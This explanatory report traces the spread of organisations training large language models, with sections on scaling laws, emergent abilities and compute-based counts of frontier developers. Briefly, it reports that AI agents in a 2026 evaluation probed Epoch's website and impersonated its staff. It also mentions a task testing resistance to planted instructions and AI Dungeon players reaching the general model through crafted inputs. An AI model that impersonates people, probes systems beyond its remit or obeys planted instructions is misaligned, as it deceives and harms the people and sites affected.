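# The spread of organisations training ever-larger AI models, and their incentives to release them despite possible harm

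## The 2022 prediction and the argument behind it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Building one, a process called training, takes very large amounts of computing power. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI announced its model GPT-3. Over the next two years, companies in China, South Korea, Israel, Britain and the United States announced models of roughly the same size or larger. In February 2022 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company then about a year old, published a forecast of where this trend would lead.

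Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, expected the next few years to bring "a proliferation of actors building ever-larger models". They wrote that these actors would have strong motives to deploy the models even though doing so might harm society, possibly in ways nobody could predict. In September 2022, Anthropic condensed the paper into a policy memo of the same title, which predicted that such models would "increasingly be developed and deployed despite their potential for harm".

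The forecast gives no number of developers, no model size and no date more specific than "the next few years". Claiming that developers will have "strong motivations" to deploy their models is weaker than claiming that they will release whatever they build. "Proliferation" could also mean at least two things: that more organisations train models as large as GPT-3, or that more organisations keep up with the largest model of the day. One of these numbers can rise while the other falls.

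### Training and compute

A developer here means an organisation that trains its own large model rather than only using or adapting somebody else's. A model consists mostly of parameters (also called weights), the numbers that a fixed architecture combines to turn an input into an output. In a training run, the developer's computers pass text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this until the data or the budget runs out. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens for the largest version.

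*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of training compute in regulation, defines it as the total number of operations that training takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOPS properly means operations per second, but many papers use both words for the total, according to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021). Training compute is the speed a chip actually reaches multiplied by the number of chips and the training time in seconds.

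Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), according to a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). This is about six operations per parameter per token, so the total rises with both the size of the model and the length of the training run. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, about 300 times GPT-3's total, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of a review by an international group of scientists.

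A model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. Gopher, a model from the London laboratory DeepMind, has 280 billion parameters and took 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP to train. DeepMind's later Chinchilla has only 70 billion but took slightly more compute, because DeepMind trained it on about four times as much text. This matters because Anthropic's researchers counted developers by the parameters of their models, while later regulation and forecasting mostly use compute. Compute is the better measure of what a training run costs, but *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that there is no standard method for measuring it. The EU's AI Act suggests counting the operations used to refine a model and to generate artificial training data, as well as those in the main run.

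### What release means

Deploying or releasing a model means making it available for use, which a company can do in several ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a web page or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answer). It can publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Or it can use the model only inside the company, which still counts as deployment because the model is doing real tasks with real effects. A company can also use more than one route at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright, describes how Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion both through a hosted website and as a download.

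Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides the range more finely, into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that a downloadable model usually comes with its weights and architecture while the developer withholds other parts, whereas a fully open model also comes with its source code, training data and documentation. For harm, the distinction between selling access and publishing weights matters more. A company that sells access can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off, but a company that publishes weights cannot recall the copies other people have already made.

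Running a model also takes compute. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most of the compute available for AI goes to running models rather than training them, and the largest models are too big to run efficiently at scale on consumer hardware. So far fewer people can make much use of a large open-weight model than can download it.

### The argument as five premises

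Ganguli and colleagues did not set out their reasoning as a numbered argument. Put in that form, it goes roughly like this:

1. Larger training runs bring foreseeable returns.
2. So more organisations will pay for them.
3. Nobody can fully foresee the capabilities and harms of a particular model.
4. A developer's gain from releasing a model outweighs the part of the harm that the developer itself bears.
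5. No standard or rule holds the developer back.

Therefore many organisations will train ever-larger models and release them despite possible harm.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* argues that the returns are foreseeable because of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's average prediction error from compute, data and model size. These formulas don't predict specific abilities, so a developer can know that its next model will be better overall without knowing which new things it will do. The predictable improvement attracts investment, and developers discover the unexpected abilities later, sometimes after release.

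The paper never states the fourth premise, that a good part of the harm falls on people other than the developer. It describes what developers gain and gives examples of harms that had already happened. Microsoft's chatbot Tay produced hateful language after the company put it online without proper scrutiny, and other models reproduced private information from their training data. The paper also mentions models that could help with disinformation campaigns. But it doesn't discuss how much of such harm comes back to the developer, for example through lawsuits or lost customers, and a footnote sets aside the question of who receives the economic value. The step from "strong motives" to "release despite harm" depends on the fourth premise, because if a developer had to pay for all the damage its model did, uncertainty about that damage would be a reason to hold the model back.

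The premise about rules concerns 2022, when the European Commission had proposed AI legislation but there were no agreed standards for safe deployment. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still described most risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements.

### Motives and barriers

Ganguli and colleagues named three motives for building and deploying large models, and the economic one is the most important to their argument. If a company can estimate what a model of a given size will cost and roughly how well it will perform, it can decide whether the model is worth building. Much other research requires open-ended spending and may produce nothing. Even if a search engine company cannot say in advance which queries a better model will improve, it can expect the model to improve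 enough of them to justify the cost.

The scientific motive is that researchers in fields from linguistics to law may need large models to study their capabilities, and people who design new algorithms need them for testing. This is a weaker reason to expect more developers because, as the authors acknowledge, much of that research requires only access to a large model. The remaining motive is prestige. A large model brings publicity to the institution that built it, helps it recruit scarce researchers, can raise sales of its unrelated services, and may serve national pride.

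They weighed these against three barriers to entry. The first was money and engineering talent. They estimated that training GPT-3 cost several million dollars, and it also took engineers who could keep a large cluster of chips working on one job. About ten years earlier, a graduate student had trained AlexNet, one of the larger AI models of its day, on a single desktop machine for a few thousand dollars. The second barrier was safety. Developers had no robust way to stop a model from producing offensive text, find its biases before release, or keep it from making up facts. They could also expect to discover more problems after release.

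The third barrier listed in the paper is the lack of shared standards, on the grounds that each developer then has to work out its own release policy, which makes deployment harder and riskier. But in the argument above, the same lack of standards helps release go ahead, because no outside rule forbids it. Both can be true, since a cautious developer loses time writing its own rules and a less cautious one can skip that work.

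### The developers that followed GPT-3

The main evidence that large models were already spreading is a timeline of public announcements of language models with 100 to 530 billion parameters. The version Anthropic reproduced in the memo has ten entries.

| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | USA | 175 |
| Pan-Gu | Huawei | China | 200 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | 204 |
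| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | 178 |
| FLAN | Google | USA | 137 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | USA | 530 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | 246 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | UK / USA | 280 |
| Ernie 3.0 Titan | Baidu | China | 260 |
| LaMDA | Google | USA | 137 |

Nine models followed GPT-3, from eight developers if Microsoft and Nvidia count as one. Their announcements cluster together, starting about a year after OpenAI's. Ganguli and colleagues took this as a sign that the economic incentives to build such models, and the prestige incentives to announce them, were "quite strong". If anything, the list understates how many models followed, because it leaves out those that specialise in code or combine text with images. It also omits "sparse" models, which are hard to compare by size because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

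Announcement dates are a poor guide to when developers became able to build these models. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, dates the production of Gopher to December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, and estimates that DeepMind held back the paper for nine months. The announcements therefore bunched together partly because of when companies chose to publish. The study also supports the idea that foreseeable returns attract developers. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3, but they seem to have lacked the insight that it would be so useful and that the gains from scaling were so predictable. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than any other factor to speed up the development of similar models.

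It also shows how narrow the group was. The researcher was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this type had come from a company with machine learning among its main activities and more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with universities or a state body. Compute was the main obstacle, with expertise second, which fits the barriers that Anthropic's researchers named. (The estimate for GPT-3's final training run is $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million, so "several million" may have been low.)

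The timeline is weaker evidence for the second half of the prediction, about release, because a company can announce a model it has trained without letting anyone use it. By Rethink Priorities' count, none of the comparable models before Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022 had widely accessible weights.

### The gap between companies and universities

All the developers in the table are companies, and Ganguli and colleagues tried to measure how far universities had fallen behind. They labelled each run in an existing dataset of large AI training runs as academic or industrial, mainly by where the first author worked. The compute used in the largest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in about a decade, while the academic share of compute-intensive results had fallen sharply. The largest language models that anyone could freely download in early 2022 had between 6 and 20 billion parameters,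 roughly 10 to 100 times fewer than the companies' own. Academics who wanted to study the bigger models mostly had to use a company's API, and often had to pay for it.

The authors warned that these data are incomplete. They counted a first author with both a university and a company post as industry, which makes the gap look somewhat wider. But the dataset has no compute figures for the models that companies run in search engines or self-driving cars, and including them would widen the gap. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) also found industry ahead, with industry-only teams accounting for about 81% of large-scale models in 2022. The divide may be smaller in China, where government-sponsored laboratories pay for large training runs.

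### A forecast from inside the industry

The people who made this prediction worked for an AI developer, Anthropic. The company had announced $124 million in funding the previous May (Anthropic, 2021), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, said it aimed to build more capable AI systems and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people". A second round raised $580 million, partly for large-scale experimental infrastructure. When the paper appeared, the company's largest model had 52 billion parameters, too few for the timeline of GPT-3's successors, but the company was plainly moving towards models of that size.

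The authors' ties to an AI developer probably made their prediction better informed but less impartial. They knew the motives at first hand, and some had worked on GPT-3 and the original scaling laws. But a company that means to train and deploy large models has some interest in presenting their spread as something that will happen with or without it. The paper did not call the outcome inevitable. It argued that interventions could change it and proposed five, from subsidised compute for universities to new ways of overseeing companies.

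The next sections first test whether returns are foreseeable while particular capabilities and harms are not (premises 1 and 3). They then examine how many organisations have paid for the largest training runs and can keep paying (premise 2). Finally, they consider the claims that a developer gains from release while others bear much of the harm, and that no rule stops it (premises 4 and 5).

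## Predictable returns and unpredictable capabilities

Scaling laws let a developer partly predict what a larger training run will achieve before paying for it, because they forecast the model's average prediction error, called its loss. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a large body of text. A model with a lower loss is better at predicting the next token.

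### What a scaling law predicts

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained language models across a wide range of sizes and found that loss L falls with training compute C as a power law:

L ∝ C^(−α), where α is about 0.05

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of 10%, a loss of 2.30 in natural logarithms, would give it about 13% with ten times the compute. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%, so a thousandfold increase lowers the loss by only about 29%, and halving it takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

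These gains are small for the money spent, but a developer can calculate them before spending it. It trains a series of small models, plots loss against compute on logarithmic scales, and extends the straight line to the size it plans to train. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes predicting the finished model's loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Ganguli and colleagues called this "de-risking" the investment.

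The line holds only if model size and data grow in the right proportions, which developers at first got wrong. Chinchilla beat the much larger Gopher with about the same compute because it was trained on more text. So a scaling law predicts the results of a given training method, but a better method may exist.

Loss also doesn't directly measure capability, because it averages over every token in the test text, and very few of those tokens bear on whether a model can, for instance, find a bug in a program. The argument for predictable returns therefore also requires, as Ganguli and colleagues stated, that the developer find some economically valuable output that improves smoothly as loss falls. They tested one case and found that larger language models were steadily better at recommending items to users, with almost no training for the task.

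Revenue is even harder to predict from scaling laws, because it also depends on what rivals sell and at what price. In September 2026, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its GPT-5.6 Sol on an index run by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis (2026). That only brought it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though at about 40% of the cost per task. OpenAI could not have used a scaling law to predict how well its rival's model would score.

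### The surprises of 2022

Arithmetic is the best-known evidence that specific abilities are hard to foresee. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version managed 8%, and the full 175-billion model 80%. Gopher showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Versions under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion model scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting specific abilities to predicting the weather on a single day, which is much harder than predicting a seasonal average. In their experience, such jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They described this evidence as anecdotal and called for a systematic study.

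In their main experiment, the researchers asked language models to predict whether defendants would reoffend, a task the models had not been built for. The models received short descriptions of defendants drawn from records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had published these records along with scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

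The models' mistakes also differed by race. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included it. The model wrongly flagged a smaller share of both groups than COMPAS did, with rates of 30% for Black and 12.6% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 24%. (The model's rates imply a ratio nearer 2.4 than 2.21.) The paper says nobody should use a language model for this purpose, and warns that the COMPAS data also contain measurement errors and biases. It used the task because it made an unplanned and harmful ability easy to see.

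These two results support different claims. Addition was surprising because of when it appeared. The ability to predict reoffending grew gradually, but it was surprising that a text predictor had it at all. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, is another case of unexpected breadth. Players found inputs that made it discuss any subject, which gave them unofficial access to the general model.

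### Are the sudden jumps real?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. A sum normally scores only if every digit is right. If, for simplicity, the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^3. GPT-3's scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% would then correspond to getting single digits right less than 22%, 43% and 93% of the time, though these rates are calculated from the scores, not measured. On this account, the underlying skill improved steadily, and all-or-nothing marking hid the early progress.

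The paper supported this by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, which turned the jump into a smooth curve. It also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules that give little or no credit for near misses. In image models, choosing a suitable metric was enough to make abilities seem to appear suddenly.

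One reply is that people often care about the harsh metric. A nearly correct program may not run, and a partly correct recipe for a weapon may be harmless until the last step is right. Smooth progress on a hidden measure helps with forecasting only if somebody knows which measure to track and how it relates to success. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) also found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out sudden jumps, but denied that the published examples proved them.

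Rescoring does not help when larger models do worse on a task. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and tested the entries on models trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence containing a typing error. Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones more often corrected it, apparently because they had a stronger learned expectation of what normal sentences look like. All the winning tasks used continuous scores, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the decline.

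Some of these trends later reversed. Several tasks on which performance had fallen with size improved again in Google's larger PaLM models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved one of them, a test of whether a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome. On another task, which tested whether models could ignore instructions planted in the text they were processing, performance rose with size and then fell. This is a problem for safety testing, because a developer that studies small models may get even the direction of the trend wrong. However, the contest was designed to find exceptions, and only 11 of its 99 entries won prizes, none of them in the top two grades.

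Forecasts of performance on individual tasks have had mixed results. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. It also found that apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

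Forecasts are better when they combine results from many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that places AI models and benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale of general capability, and uses it to make simple forecasts. The method gives each benchmark an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in general capability produces a large jump in the score. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

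This partly reconciles the two sides. A sudden jump in scores can still be predictable if enough models have already taken the test to fit a curve to their results. This doesn't work for abilities that nobody has thought to test. A curve of average performance also doesn't show the worst thing a model might do in an unfamiliar setting. In October 2026, for example, agents in an outside evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff.

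Nobody can fully foresee a model's capabilities and harms, mainly because people can ask a model to do so many different things. The dispute over metrics doesn't affect that reason. Examples of sudden jumps in capability are weaker evidence, because some were artefacts of scoring and developers can now anticipate others. Developers can still foresee some capabilities and harms. A developer in 2026 can expect its next model to be better at programming, and can expect people to misuse that skill, even if it can't say how.

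### Do larger training runs still pay?

The other half of the argument was challenged in 2025. The original scaling laws describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Post-training then adapts the model for use, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. It probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released just over five months earlier, and some commentators concluded that scaling was dead.

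GPT-4.5 is weak evidence for that conclusion. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the commentator tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other, so that better methods would explain little of the difference between them. GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, fell on the extended trend line or slightly above it. The comparison is rough because it uses one company's models to judge another's, but it suggests that the larger training run improved performance about as much as a developer should have expected.

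GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on Epoch's index, the highest of any model without the new reinforcement-learning methods, but OpenAI's own o1, which used them, had reached 142.7 ten weeks earlier. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster". The predictable improvement in the model did not bring a predictable return, because reinforcement learning had become a better use of the money in the meantime.

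Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Developers then introduced "reasoning models", which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch estimated, from limited data, that these methods could match earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. Tripling the small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the large pre-training one, at a fraction of the price.

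The scores of two Chinese models are consistent with this. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 on the index. DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, scored 139.7. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it lacked the post-training data, the compute for experiments and the time, since Anthropic was ahead on coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5. Epoch also expected the saving in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon make up a large share of the total, and tripling it would cost nearly as much as tripling all training compute. Epoch therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*,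 credits large investments in pre-training as well as reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because large investments could mean many different amounts of compute.

Capabilities kept improving while this was happening. Epoch found that the highest score on its index rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the reasoning methods. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point increase roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

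The record on 1 September 2026 was 162.5, which Claude Fable 5 had set in June. Nearly three months without a new record is not a slowdown, as a longer gap followed o1. But the forecast is looser than the steady line suggests. For 1 January 2027 Epoch's trend gives 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176, and ten points is more than eight months of progress at the current rate. (Epoch changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, so later editions may give somewhat different values.)

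The index cannot show that larger training runs caused the rise, because its method uses no information about compute. It measures the combined result of everything developers did, and their total spending grew fast. By November 2026, Epoch estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though part of that pays for serving customers. Even so, the index rose by a constant number of points a year while budgets multiplied every year, which is similar to the returns described by the original power law.

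Some of the gain now comes after training, when a model uses more compute on each answer. OpenAI's "Pro" versions do this, and in five pairs on the index they scored between 0.3 and 3 points above the standard versions. This can also make harm harder to foresee, because testing a model with one amount of compute may miss what a customer can get it to do with more.

Higher index scores also may not bring in more money. Developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which inflates the scores. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, then the top two models on its index. A model that falls short of that standard can still be useful to a business, but the result shows that even the highest-scoring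 models can fall well short of dependable work.

The premise that larger training runs bring foreseeable returns therefore needs rewording. Developers that spent more on compute overall had good reason to expect steadily better models, and they got them, but they could not have calculated in 2022 that the best returns would come from reinforcement learning. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). This is much closer to the open-ended research spending that scaling laws were supposed to make unnecessary. A company thinking of entering the field can still count on frontier models improving, but it can be less sure that its own spending will produce some of that progress.

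## How many organisations train at the largest scale, now and by 2030

By mid-2025, twelve organisations had each trained at least one model with 10^25 FLOP or more. Only five of them had trained or started a model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and only two had passed 10^26 FLOP. All three counts come from the same Epoch AI table of large models. Each is a reasonable count of the organisations training at the largest scale, so testing the premise that more organisations will pay for larger training runs requires choosing a definition first.

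### Four ways to define the frontier

Many organisations train models above a low fixed threshold, meaning a constant amount of training compute. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI apply to models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. That is about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the EU's AI Office wrote to more than 30 AI companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The total must be higher, because companies that had published a summary did not get this letter. But the rules can also cover a company that modifies somebody else's model, so some of the 30 may not be developers.

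Models can be counted above a fixed compute threshold or above one that rises with the largest training run, for instance at one tenth of its compute. After GPT-3, the two counts moved in opposite directions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives both for Epoch's database of notable models. The number of models above 10^23 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-3, rose from 9 in 2021 to 54 in 2023. Over the same period, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest fell from 19 a year to 11.

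Another option is to rank models and call the top few the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI Models* defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when they were released, while an April 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* used the top 5. A ranking can show whether newcomers are displacing established developers, but not whether the number of developers is growing, because the number of places is fixed.

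The last definition ignores compute and is based on how many months a developer's best model is behind the best one available. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, so a gap of seven points equals about six months. This definition can include developers that a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek has no model among the 33 in Epoch's table, yet its R1 was only three points behind OpenAI's o1, or about two and a half months at that rate. The AI Index (2026), an annual review of the field, describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable, so the count under this definition depends heavily on how long a lag one allows.

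The 2022 forecast was about organisations "building ever-larger models", and the count that uses the moving threshold matches that claim most closely. It is also the easiest count to get wrong, because an error about the size of the largest run changes the threshold for every other developer.

### The developers on Epoch's list

To build its table, Epoch AI reviewed the releases of seven companies that it knew had enough hardware, including Google, Meta and ByteDance. It then searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above 10^25 FLOP. It also checked the most popular large models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. Sorting the 33 results by developer gives this list:

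| Developer | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Largest model with a compute estimate | Estimate (10^25 FLOP) | Share of Grok-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 14% |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 | 11% |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 33% |
| xAI | 2 | Grok-3 | 46 | 100% |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 | 11% |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 | 8% |
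| Mistral | 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 | 5% |
| Inflection | 2 | Inflection-2 | 1.0 | 2% |
| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro | 2.5 | 5% |
| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 | 4% |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 | 2% |
| Saudi Aramco | 1 | Metabrain | 1.1 | 2% |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models, and Epoch has no high-precision estimate for any of them. It labels ten of the 19 "speculative". In its main database, that label means a figure could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. For most of these ten, Epoch gives no figure and infers that the model is above the threshold from its quality and the developer's hardware.

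The total of twelve developers doesn't depend on these guesses, because each of the three companies would still have at least two models on the list without the ten speculative entries. The total depends much more on the threshold. Inflection, Huawei and Saudi Aramco are all within about 10% of it, and raising it to 2 × 10^25 would remove them and Nvidia, leaving eight developers. Epoch also found 22 other models that it believed were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out, and some may belong to developers not on the list.

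The count of five near the frontier is less certain, because the highest numerical estimates for Google and Meta are only just above one tenth of Grok-3's compute, which is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta was still training its model when Epoch made the estimate. Google's case is probably stronger than it looks from its estimate, because Epoch gives no number for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about three. Epoch estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores, which is about three times its estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4.5 instead used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as tmychow assumed, the total would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI would be a third developer above 10^26. When Epoch tested its method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

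A running total like this never falls, even if a developer stops trying to keep up. Kumar and Manning named Inflection in April 2025 as one of the newcomers training at the frontier. Inflection's last model in the table, Inflection-2.5, used about one forty-sixth of Grok-3's compute.

Comparing the table with the 2022 timeline of GPT-3's successors gives a better idea of which developers entered and left. OpenAI, Google (which now includes DeepMind), Huawei and Nvidia appear in both. Naver, AI21 Labs, Microsoft, Inspur and Baidu were on the 2022 timeline but have no model among the 33, although some may have trained one of the 22 uncertain cases. The other eight developers in the newer table are new, including start-ups such as Mistral and the state-controlled oil company Saudi Aramco. The number of developers therefore grew only modestly in three years, although many of the developers changed,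 while the threshold for inclusion rose about thirtyfold, from GPT-3's compute to 10^25 FLOP.

As of late November 2026, the newest models in the table were from mid-2025. The closest thing to a later count is based on hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) names five developers as the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These are the same five companies that come within a factor of ten of Grok-3. Epoch's central estimates range from 615,000 H100 equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI, where one equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimates include computing power used for research and serving customers as well as training. Epoch chose which companies to study and included none from China, so the list doesn't rule out a sixth developer at this scale.

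An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 615,000 H100s would complete about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so even the smallest of the five could train a model above 10^26 FLOP in that time with about 5% of its chips. Lack of hardware is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason that only two developers are known to have passed that mark by mid-2025.

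### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning started with the total compute that the world will use for AI and worked down to individual models. They combined two estimates of how fast that total is growing. Training compute in Epoch's database grew 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023, while the researcher Romeo Dean forecast growth of 3.4 times a year for all AI work. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight, which they acknowledged was subjective, and got about 4.1 times a year.

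They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and serving customers. This is one of the less certain inputs, because the training share in a model built by Epoch is 90% for 2025 and 70% for later years.

The next step is to set the largest training run's share of each year's total training compute. Training GPT-3 used 46% of the known total in 2020, and the largest run of 2024 used about 10%. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5% and 50%, and weighted their simulations towards the lower end because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale.

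Finally, they divided the compute among models of different sizes. In past data, the fraction of training compute spent on models up to a given size follows a simple rule:

A(m) = m^k, where k is between 0.9 and 1.1

Here m is a model's compute divided by that of the year's largest model. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest account for 90% of the compute, and smaller models account for the other 10%. Models between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest account for 9%. Each band has a tenth of the compute of the band above it, but its models are also ten times smaller, so every band contains about the same number of models. The simulation drew models at random from each band until it had used up the band's compute, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

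| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The fixed counts climb steeply while the moving count stays flat, and a short calculation explains why. Let T be the year's total training compute and s the largest run's share of it. The largest model then takes sT, and a typical model within a factor of ten of it takes about sT/√10. With 0.9T to spend on such models, the number of them is

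0.9T ÷ (sT/√10) ≈ 2.8/s

The total T cancels out, so the number of models near the frontier depends only on the largest run's share of T, however fast compute grows. A share of 16%, roughly the middle of the assumed range, gives 18 models, close to the simulated medians. A share of 50% gives about 6, and 5% gives about 57.

The number of new models above a fixed threshold rises each year because the compute used to train the largest models keeps growing. Growth of 4.1 times a year is about six tenths of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. If each factor of ten contains about 15 models, the number of new models above the threshold should rise by about nine each year. The medians in the table imply a similar rise of eight to ten a year, from 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 to 32, 40 and 48 in the following three years.

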